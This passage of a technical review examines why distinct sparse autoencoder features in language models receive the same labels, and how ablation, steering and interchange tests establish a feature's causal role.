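| Neuronpedia's labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 13,300 | 0.406 |
| The new method | 3.74% | 7,500 | 0.383 |

The default labels do worse than the 10% expected of labels unrelated to decoder directions, so the features with the least similar directions were more likely than other pairs to get similar labels. One possible reason is that the pairs with the lowest cosines point in opposite directions, and such features can concern the same subject. A feature that promotes "is" and suppresses "are" might well get a label similar to that of a feature that does the reverse. The measure would count this pair the same way as two unrelated features that share a vague label.

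These percentages are shares of pairs, so they are not comparable with McCann's 82.1%, which is a share of features. In McCann's collection, about 3% of all pairs of features have the same label, and "plural nouns" accounts for roughly two thirds of those pairs. *SAEExplainer* also sets its cut-off relative to each method's own labels, so a score of 15.92% does not mean that 15.92% of the pairs have interchangeable labels.

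More importantly, the result depends heavily on the labeller. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the figure by more than half, although the features and their directions stayed the same. Much of the sharing among default labels must therefore come from vague labelling. For instance, Neuronpedia's default labels for two features with dissimilar directions were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The new method described the first in terms of HTML and CSS elements, and the second in terms of code that fills and migrates databases.

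The new method gives the explainer the feature's decoder direction in place of a list of texts. It scales the direction to the size of the activation at a placeholder token, then adds it to the explainer's own residual stream after the second layer:

$$h' = h + \frac{\|h\|}{\|d_j\|}\,d_j$$

Here $h$ is the explainer's activation at the placeholder. Training starts with Neuronpedia's default labels, so that the explainer learns the format of the task. The explainer then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four texts that fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the target feature's highest activation on any of the four. The last step of the cycle trains the explainer to prefer higher-scoring candidates, and the cycle of writing, scoring and training then runs a second time.

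This procedure penalises vague labels, because texts that fit a vague label often fail to activate the feature. Neuronpedia described one Gemma-2-9B feature as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions, but a text based on that label did not activate the feature. The new label named the Dart programming language, and a text based on it produced an activation of about 136, compared with a highest value of about 81 on Neuronpedia. The training does not compare a feature's label with the labels of other features, so the reduction in label sharing is a by-product of greater precision.

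Making labels more distinct does not necessarily make them much better at predicting a feature's effects. *SAEExplainer* also includes a steering test, in which a judge reads a label and three sets of generated text, then picks the set that came from amplifying the labelled feature. On the same Llama layer, the judge succeeded for 69% of the default labels, 72% of Claude's and 76% of the new ones, compared with 33% for guessing. The gain is modest compared with the fall in the sharing measure from 15.92% to 3.74%. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-9B, generating more candidates per feature led to labels that were better for generating texts that activate the feature but worse at describing what steering does. The steering test covers one feature at a time, so it does not show whether two features with similar labels have similar effects. The sharing figures come from one layer of one model.

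### Why detection scores cannot register sharing

The usual score for a label would not have revealed that other features share it. A feature's detection score depends on its label and on which test texts activate it, not on other features' labels. If 100 more features were labeled "plural nouns", the first feature's score would stay the same. The same is true of simulation, OpenAI's 2023 method of predicting activations from a description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* names simulation and detection as the two dominant approaches to scoring.

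McCann proves a narrower result. Let $a_j(t)$ be 1 if text $t$ activates feature $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $S(j)$ be any score that depends only on the label $L(j)$ and the values of $a_j$ on a test set $T$. Then

$$L(j) = L(k)\ \text{ and }\ a_j(t) = a_k(t)\ \text{for all } t \in T \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(j) = S(k)$$

The two features have the same score because they share both of the things that determine it.

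The weak point is the assumption that exactly the same texts activate both features. McCann acknowledges that this assumption is strong, but argues that features with the same label should still have similar activity and therefore similar scores. McCann does not test this claim, and the notes about algebra and other contexts suggest that it often fails.

Suppose all plural nouns activate one feature, while only plural nouns in algebra textbooks activate another. Both have the label "plural nouns", and a perfect judge scores them. The first feature gets a score of 1. For the second, the judge recognises all of the active texts, but if 60% of the inactive texts contain a plural noun, the judge wrongly accepts those too. The score is then (1 + 0.4)/2, or 0.7. Detection can therefore penalise a label that is too broad, as long as the concept is common enough to appear in the inactive texts. The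 score does not show whether any other feature has the same label.

When the assumption does hold, no description of inputs could distinguish the two features, so the shared label is not a mistake about inputs. OpenAI's imagined full-stop neurons are an example.

McCann also argues that selecting labels by detection score will favour generic descriptions that are true of a whole group of features. The results in *SAEExplainer* suggest that this depends on how labels are tested. Its training also selects labels by activity, but it tests whether new texts produced from a label activate the feature, and generic labels did badly on that test. McCann proposes two corrections to detection: dividing each score by the number of features that share the label, and testing whether a label separates a feature from its closest neighbours.

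### High scores in random networks

Labels can also score well when a network's weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. Some versions used the models' initial weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

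Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features per SAE and then scored them. The main score came from fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and detection gave a similar result. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so a word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. The scores can therefore indicate whether some structure is present, but that structure need not come from training.

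Most of the structure in the random networks seems to come from the words themselves. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word appears, so an SAE can find features for single words. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". Such features are easy to label, and the labels are easy to check. But an untrained network cannot predict text, so an accurate label for the "papers" feature is no evidence that the feature helps the network do anything.

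Heap and colleagues found that a simple additional measure did separate trained networks from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has zero entropy. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay lower in the random ones. In the random networks, features active on more tokens also had worse labels, whereas some features in the trained networks were active on many different tokens and still had labels that fitted them well. An average score hides this difference.

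Trained networks more clearly outscored random ones in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra. McCann cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines also matched trained SAEs on interpretability scores.

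Later work found further problems with the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the explainer model and the wording of the labels, and found that these choices contributed more to the variation in scores than differences between SAEs did. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined evaluation data, including Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2, and found structural shortcuts that can be used instead of reading the label.

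*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE features to concepts that people have marked in images, instead of asking a language model to write and score labels. The matching scores were clearly higher for trained SAEs than for an untrained SAE or random activations, although another metric, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Human annotations may therefore provide a better test than machine labels. But the study used an image model and did not test a trained SAE on a network with random weights, the case that Heap and colleagues found hard to detect.

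## Why distinct features receive one label

Fewer features would share a label if labels were better, but some still would, because SAEs often represent one concept with several features. How they do this affects whether features with the same label also have the same effects.

### Splitting

An SAE with a larger dictionary tends to divide a broad feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the example of San Francisco, which had a single feature in an SAE with one million features, two in one with four million, and eleven in one with 34 million. The label "San Francisco" could be accurate for all eleven. The paper also compares several coffee features that probably came from a split, and finds that their descriptions barely distinguish them.

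The effects of split features should be similar to the extent that the features add the same direction. Suppose each narrow feature adds a shared vector $c$ plus a vector of its own that is perpendicular to $c$ and to the other features' vectors. If all of these specific vectors have length $s$, the cosine between two of the features is

$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose two features' directions have a part in common, and each also has a specific part orthogonal to the shared part and to the other's specific part. Their cosine similarity is 0.8 if each specific part is half as long as the shared part, and 0.5 if all the parts are equally long. For example, two San Francisco features might both make the city's name more likely, while one also promotes words about bridges and the other promotes words about baseball.

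Splitting can also separate meanings that have little in common. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. If both kept the label "bank", an engineer should expect the two features to have quite different effects.

### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs that fit its label because a more specific feature is active instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that is inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" is active there, and its decoder direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely, because one feature that points along the sum of the two directions needs less total activation than two separate features.

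Features related by absorption should have different effects. Ablating the "starts with S" feature has no effect on "short", because its activation there is already zero. Ablating the "short" feature removes information about both the first letter and the word itself. An engineer trying to remove first-letter information would have to find both features, and the label "the word 'short'" would not help much in finding the second.

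Absorption leads to a shared label when the specific feature covers a broader group of inputs. For example, a general plural feature might be inactive in algebra textbooks because an algebra plural feature is active there. Both could be labelled "plural nouns", although this label omits the general feature's gap. Researchers can look for such gaps with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept from the model's activations. A gap is likely where the probe responds strongly, the general feature is inactive, and another active feature has a direction similar to the probe's.

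### One direction with different triggers

Two features can add nearly the same direction while being active on different inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this feature sharding. In its hypothetical example, an SAE has several features for colour, each active only when colour occurs with another factor, such as a grammatical role.

The sparsity penalty does little to prevent sharding, because features that are rarely active together add no more to it than a single feature would. The penalty does discourage features with the same encoder, because the SAE could reduce it by merging them.

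In an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. The researchers added each feature's direction, at equal strength, to 18 prompts at positions where neither feature was active. This raised the logit for a chosen token, "aim", by an average of 0.56 for the first feature and 0.61 for the second. The cosine between their effects was 0.94, but only 0.74 between their decoder directions.

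Like the imagined algebra and novel features, these two are therefore nearly interchangeable for steering, at least on these prompts, but not for ablation. A labeller might call both features "determiners", which hides the fact that they have different triggers. Giving them separate labels would instead hide how similar their effects are.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also measured how often features with similar decoder directions are active at different positions. On average, 21.5% of such pairs were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions were largely contained within the other's, which the paper considers compatible with absorption. These figures do not cleanly separate sharding from absorption, because a general feature that is completely inactive on "short" would also have no overlap with the "short" feature.

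Features with near-parallel partners are more common among those that account for most of an SAE's activity. The paper ranked features by their average share of total activation. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many partners with a decoder cosine above 0.7 as the average active feature.

### Labels too short to record a difference

Some labels leave out differences between features that would be easy to describe. In the collection McCann studied, 73% of the labels have three words or fewer. Of the 70 features with annotators' notes, 39 have notes with qualifiers such as "mostly" or "except". In their notes on "plural nouns" features, the annotators wrote that one is active mainly on objects in prepositional phrases, and that others predict particular words such as "are" and "were". Features that predict "are" should push the model towards a different tense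 from those that predict "were", so their effects should differ even though they share a label.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) examined features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on the equals sign in sums such as "5+3=". They ran all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and plotted each feature's activation on a ten-by-ten grid. A feature for "the first number is 5" fills one row of the grid. The label "addition" would suit both this feature and one for "the first number is 6", but replacing one with the other could well change the model's answer.

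A longer label would solve this problem. It would not solve splitting, absorption or sharding, although it could make them easier to notice.

### Dictionary size and random seed

The number of features that share a label depends on both the SAE and the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two EleutherAI researchers trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

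Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. The overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. Even with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.87, although its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Labels can also recur when the match is imperfect. Two features with a similarity of 0.75 both had labels about percentage signs that mark proportions, and both labels scored at least 0.95.

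The language model was the same every time, so a feature that appears with one seed but not another is not part of the model in the way a neuron or layer is. The paper suggests treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Adding a feature's direction still changes the model's output, whether or not another SAE would have found that direction. But the number of San Francisco features in a model is defined only for a given dictionary.

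Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that better training can make features much more consistent across runs. They matched the features from different runs and averaged the absolute cosine between their decoder directions. This average reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each input and sets the rest to zero.

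An average cosine similarity of 0.80 is not directly comparable with a 30% share of matched features. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80, but a quarter of the features would still lack a good match. But the choice of measure probably does not explain the whole difference. In the Pythia SAEs, even the pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of only 0.72.

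The two papers also differ on which SAEs are more stable. The EleutherAI researchers found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did. Song and colleagues proved that a TopK SAE must recover the same features on every run under certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction and sufficiently varied data. On artificial data, their TopK SAE recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But that SAE had exactly as many features as the data, 16, and the right number of active features per input, and nobody knows what these numbers are for a language model, or whether they exist.

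### Copies from layer to layer

McCann found 106 labels on more than one feature, and 60 of them appear in at least two layers. McCann argues that features in different layers must be distinct mechanisms even if they share a label, because each SAE feature belongs to a single layer.

This argument doesn't account for the residual stream, where a vector added at layer 5 is still present at layer 10 unless something in between cancels it. SAEs trained on the stream after each of these layers could all learn a feature for that vector, and those features would all represent the same signal. McCann partly concedes the point, listing as a limitation that some repeated features may belong to a single circuit that routes or refines a concept.

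Cross-layer transcoders support this view. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues point out that features therefore don't need to encode the same information again at every layer. Several features from separate SAEs might thus correspond to one feature in a cross-layer transcoder.

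McCann has a stronger case for features of MLP and attention outputs, which the collection also includes. If the MLPs in two layers each output a vector for plural nouns, both contribute, even if one only reinforces the other. Even when a signal is just carried forward, ablating it at different layers can have different effects. Removing it at layer 5 affects all later layers, but if it is removed at layer 10, layers 6 to 9 can still use it.

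Cao and colleagues provide some evidence on how far features persist across layers. They represented each feature by the inputs on which it is most active, compared those inputs using the activations of a single layer, and matched each feature to its nearest counterpart in another layer. They then had a language model describe both features in each pair and judge whether the descriptions were similar. In GPT-2, 68.2% of the matches between layers 5 and 6 passed this test, compared with 23.2% of those between layers 5 and 11. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 58.6% for layers 12 and 13 to 33.6% for layers 12 and 25.

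Poor matching may account for some of the decline, and features with similar descriptions do not necessarily have similar effects. Still, McCann's rule seems too strict for neighbouring layers, where many features with the same label could well be stages of one mechanism. The rule is a safer assumption for layers that are far apart.

### Exchangeability as a test

An engineer often does not need to decide whether two features are one mechanism. The features can share a label without harm for a given purpose if replacing one with the other does not change the result.

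For two features at the same place in a model, one way to test this is to remove feature $j$ and add the direction of feature $k$ at the same strength:

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\,d_j + f_j(x)\,d_k$$

The change that remains in the output can then be compared with the effect of removing $j$ and adding nothing:

$$q(j \to k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|F(x') - F(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|F(x - f_j(x)d_j) - F(x)\|^2}$$

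A value of 0 means that $k$ replaces $j$ perfectly, and higher values are worse. At a value of 1, the replacement changes the output as much as removing $j$ would.

If $F$ is linear up to a constant, $q = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$, where $r$ is the length of $k$'s direction divided by the length of $j$'s, both measured after the map to outputs, and $c$ is the cosine between them. With effects of equal size and a cosine of 0.94, $q$ is 0.12. The toy features A and B were both labeled "plural nouns" but pushed "are" in opposite directions. Their cosine was −0.6, so $q$ is 3.2, and replacing A with B would be much worse than removing A.

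Whether two features are interchangeable depends on which output is measured. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) replaced one of 12 first-name features with another whenever the original became active, then checked which name appeared in the model's answer and how well the model solved maths problems. Two such features could be interchangeable for solving the problem but not for naming the person in it.

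The measured output also has to be sensitive to the features. Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches from another layer and measured the language model's average loss. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model judged 58.6% of the matches from their method to be similar, compared with 20.4% for a method based on decoder cosines. The losses were almost identical, at 2.74784 and 2.74774. Average loss barely distinguished the two sets of matches, so it is weak evidence that the features in either set are exchangeable.

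Redundancy can also hide differences between features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single feature of a cross-layer transcoder usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when removed alone. If two features can compensate for each other, removing both may change the answer even though removing either one alone does not. Testing whether such features matter therefore requires ablating them together.

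An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that replacing a model's activations with an edited reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture. The formula for $x'$ avoids this by changing only the edited feature's contribution.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies a related test to an image model. It ablates a feature from one SAE, separately ablates its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compares the changes in the model's output. It also tries replacements built from several features, because the second SAE might split a broad feature into narrower ones. The broad feature might then fail the test against each narrower feature but pass it against their sum. One method adds features one at a time, up to eight, and another fits a weighted sum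 of all the features in the second SAE.

### Grouping features by description

Researchers who trace circuits treat some features as interchangeable. An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. It can contain hundreds or thousands of features, so researchers group similar ones into "supernodes".

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated this step with descriptions alone in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini described each transcoder feature from five texts and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into groups. The researchers instructed it to use separate groups for features that promote a concept, suppress it or represent it, so the method relies on more than a shared topic.

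The researchers tested the method on 100 prompts that require an intermediate step, such as Texas in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The method found a group for this step in 97 of them. Setting the group's activations to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

These groups therefore had the expected effect as wholes, but their members may not be interchangeable. A few strong features could produce the effect while others did nothing or worked slightly against it. The experiment changed all the members together and did not replace one with another.

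Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features by how they responded to a few related prompts. They then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, to see whether the model would name the other state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features matched by number and layer, and 4.2% for features chosen by their influence on the output. The method did about as well with fictional characters and their authors (77.8%), but worse with products and company founders (41.7%) and with paintings and painters (18.9%). These success rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted the best of several combinations of groups and searched for an intervention strength that worked, but they did the same for the random features.

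Even successful groups leave out much of a circuit. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which carried 53% of the influence from the input to the output. Features outside the groups carried the rest. A manual grouping for the same prompt used only 21 features and carried 30%.

Descriptions worked much less well for arithmetic. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups were named after an arithmetic mechanism. Most had names such as "digit tokens" or "plus sign". In a sample of 20 of the resulting graphs, a judge given a group's description could pick out its member from ten features 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The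 groups were coherent by this standard, even though their names did not describe how the model adds.

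## How a feature's causal role is established

Patel and colleagues found groups of arithmetic features with names such as "plus sign", which describe when the features are active but not how the model adds. Only an intervention can show what a feature contributes, and the result depends on the text, the size of the change and the outcome measured. A feature's causal role therefore depends on all three, and the same feature can have different roles for different outcomes.

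Let $M$ be an outcome that the rest of the model computes from the activations $x$, such as the logit for "are". Setting feature $j$ to the value $z$ changes the outcome by

$$R_j(x, z) = M\big(x + (z - f_j(x))\,d_j\big) - M(x)$$

The causal role of feature $j$ for the outcome $M$ is this function across all texts and all values of $z$. Each of the three standard tests measures this function at particular values.

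| Test | Value of $z$ |
|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 |
| Steering | $f_j(x) + \alpha$, where the researcher chooses $\alpha$ |
| Interchange | $f_j(x')$, the feature's value on another input |

Suppose a feature has the value 5 on some text, and the outcome stays the same until the value passes 30. Neither ablation nor interchange with ordinary texts would change the outcome. Steering with an $\alpha$ of 100 might change it a lot, and all three results would be correct.

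### Ablation

If ablating a feature changes the model's output on a set of texts, the output on those texts depended on the feature's contribution. Ablation cannot show what the feature would do if it became active in other texts.

A feature can fit its label closely without having a large effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten features that each respond to one first name. The three most selective, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had the three smallest effects when ablated. Across all ten, selectivity and effect correlated at −0.56. With so few features this could well be chance (p ≈ 0.09), but the result doesn't support the idea that the features with the cleanest labels are the most important.

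In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues published a much larger test in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features that each respond to one word and its variants, so there is little doubt about the right label. They chose features whose decoder direction was unusually close to a single token's embedding, ablated each one wherever it was active in 4,096 stretches of text, and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they ablated other features of the same SAE with a similar average activation.

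The experiment was repeated at every available layer for seven combinations of model and SAE family, where a family is a set of SAEs trained with one recipe. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison features did.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
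| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The last column gives the share of features for which the token's rank stayed within about twice its original value when the edited layer's activations were converted directly into logits. Cho and colleagues interpret a high share as redundancy, meaning that other features still supply the information. This measurement does not involve later layers, so the token must be recoverable from what remains in the edited layer. But features that contribute weakly would also produce a high share.

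LlamaScope differs greatly from the other families, but its figures come from different language models, so either the model or the SAE could explain the difference. Gemma-3-1B provides a fairer comparison because both families were applied to the same model. The effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family and 18 of 25 with the other. Two features for the same word in the same model can therefore differ in causal importance because their SAEs were trained differently. The activation function alone doesn't explain this. On 627 matched tokens, BatchTopK features had larger effects than GemmaScope features, which use JumpReLU, but when the researchers varied only the activation function at one layer, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK ones.

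The effect of ablating a feature also depends on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much, on average, as ablations in the first quarter. Across the Gemma models, early ablations disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late ablations did. If a layer-2 feature and a layer-24 feature were both labeled "dogs", someone who looked only at the final logit would probably call the layer-2 feature unimportant, while someone who looked at the intermediate layers might say the same of the layer-24 feature.

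A small effect from ablating a feature is hard to interpret. The feature may do nothing, other features may carry the same information, or later parts of the model may compensate for the ablation.

### Steering

Steering adds signal, so redundant features cannot mask its effect. In *Many Are My Names* (August 2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues argued for steering in both directions instead of ablating. They studied features in Gemma-3-4B-IT that distinguish the model's default assistant voice from the characters it plays. They argued that ablation understates a feature's role because an SAE may split one representation among several features, and because the model can recover the same information from another token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. If they knew this from steering, the check is weak evidence that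 ablation understates the role, because steering could instead be overstating it.

The case for both adding and subtracting a feature's direction is stronger, because subtracting it can reveal an effect that adding it does not suggest. For some features, adding the direction made text more literary, and subtracting it brought back the assistant's voice.

The size of the change is the main weakness. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice the feature's highest activation in their data at every token. Few features are ever that active, let alone at every token. Negative steering is even less natural, because a feature's activation is never below zero. Ablation already removes the feature's whole contribution, so subtracting more tests how the model responds to the opposite direction. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range, so they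 analyse only the direction and consistency of an effect, not how it grows with steering strength.

A feature can have a strong and consistent steering effect on a behaviour even if the model does not normally use it for that behaviour. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found an example in Pythia-70M using beginnings of sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees", where the next verb should agree with "dog". Setting one MLP feature to a high value at the last word strongly promoted plural verbs. But on unedited sentences, the feature's value depended on the noun inside the clause ("woman") and not on the subject, so the model cannot be relying on it to choose the right verb here. The label "promotes plural verbs" accurately describes the effect of steering, but ablating the feature would not stop plural agreement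 in these sentences.

The same study found that only some of the Pythia-70M features that could be labeled "plural nouns" affect the verb when altered. It also found that slopes were an unreliable shortcut. In one type of sentence, a search based on them missed two plural features, although changing either one by a realistic amount had a strong effect.

### Interchange

An interchange intervention uses only values that the feature takes on real inputs. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, built a set of tests around this idea in October. Each test starts with a pair of matched inputs, one on which the behaviour is more common (the target) and one on which it is less common (the comparison). Installation copies the feature's value from the target into the comparison, and removal does the reverse. The score for installation is the share of the natural difference that the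 copied value reproduces:

$$\text{installation score} = \frac{B_{\text{installed}} - B_{\text{comparison}}}{B_{\text{target}} - B_{\text{comparison}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{target}}$ and $B_{\text{comparison}}$ are the average levels of the behaviour on the unedited inputs, and $B_{\text{installed}}$ is the average on the comparison inputs after installation. A score of 1 means the feature's value is enough to produce the whole difference. The score for removal is the share of the difference that disappears when the target receives the comparison's value.

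In a third test, downstream rescue, researchers make an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. They then restore the feature to its original value, leave the earlier edit in place, and measure how much of the lost behaviour returns.

Che and Li first checked that the tests could detect a real effect. They took 147 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and edited them all together. The singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's averaged 4.10 after singular nouns and −3.21 after plural ones. Setting the features to their singular-noun values after plural nouns raised this difference to 3.71, which is 95% of the way to 4.10. Editing random sets of 147 features that were active about as often changed it by only 0.28 to 0.65.

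Solinsky and Pakhomov used a similar measure between features. Across many pairs of sentences, they copied the value of one early plural feature from "dog" into the matching sentence with "dogs". On average, this moved a later feature that helps select plural verbs 75% of the way to its value in the singular sentence.

### Two published features under test

Che and Li mainly studied two features of Gemma 2 2B-IT that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. One is more active on entities the model has learned facts about, such as famous films, and the other on entities it hasn't learned about. Ferrando and colleagues had found that steering with the "unknown entity" feature makes the model decline to answer.

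Che and Li reproduced this result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the share of responses without a substantive answer from 33.0% to 79.0%. At every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, they added a steering vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

They then used 400 new questions and changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its natural range, raised abstention by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to 117.8, the value the published steering reaches, raised abstention by 12 points. The highest value on any unedited question was 31.7. Comparing the 12 points with the 1.5 isolates the effect of leaving the natural range. The 46 points are not directly comparable with either figure, because that edit covered more tokens.

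Interchange gave similar results. In 148 matched pairs, the model abstained on 30% of questions about known entities and 58% of those about unknown ones. The table shows how much of this difference the features account for. It also gives results for the agreement features and for two directions that Che and Li computed themselves, each the difference between a model's average activations on unknown and known entities.

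| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| "Unknown entity" feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known entity" feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

None of the four results for the published features is clearly different from zero. But the sample is small, and the interval for installing the "unknown entity" feature reaches 0.34, so that feature could account for up to about a third of the difference. The results rule out either feature accounting for most of it.

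A separate, more precise experiment on the "known entity" feature compared prompts that used a common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") with prompts that used a rare one ("BFP4F"). Across 500 pairs, the common name raised the accuracy of answers by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at one token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The residual stream at that token therefore contained the information that improved the answers, but this feature did not carry it.

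The Gemma direction and the "unknown entity" feature could share a label, since both distinguish unknown entities from known ones at the same place in the same model. But removing the direction eliminated 61% of the difference, while removing the feature eliminated 7%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. This is a clear case of one label with two causal roles, although the direction is not an SAE feature.

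The Llama direction shows why installation and removal must be tested separately. Installing its value is almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing it has little effect. Che and Li caution that the low removal score could understate the direction's contribution, because other components may supply the same information. The effect of an intervention also depends on the layers and tokens where it is applied. Setting a refusal direction to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, whereas ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

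Interchange can still produce an unnatural combination of activations, even when the value it sets is natural for that feature. The results also depend on how the value is written into the model. Adding one unit of the "unknown entity" feature's decoder direction raised the encoder's reading of that feature by only about 0.28, so Che and Li had to add roughly 3.5 times as much to reach the value they wanted. For the agreement features, they also tried a method that matched the requested values far more exactly, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE's activations, so matching the SAE's values more closely can make the edit less accurate for the model.

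### What the SAE leaves out

What an SAE fails to reconstruct limits every test on its features. Ablating one feature leaves the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, in place. If the error also contains information about the feature's concept, the model can still use it after the ablation, and the feature will seem less important than the concept is.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, proposed a way to check for this on a specific task. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They measured the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in GPT-2 Small. Their sufficiency test replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and measures how much of this difference survives. Their necessity test does the opposite, and replaces $x$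 with its average over many such sentences plus the error:

$$x \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[x] + (x - \hat{x})$$

If the difference falls as much as it does when only the average remains, the error contains little information relevant to the task. If it falls less, some of the relevant information lies outside the dictionary, and ablating any number of features would not remove it. This check applies to the dictionary as a whole and should come before conclusions about individual features.

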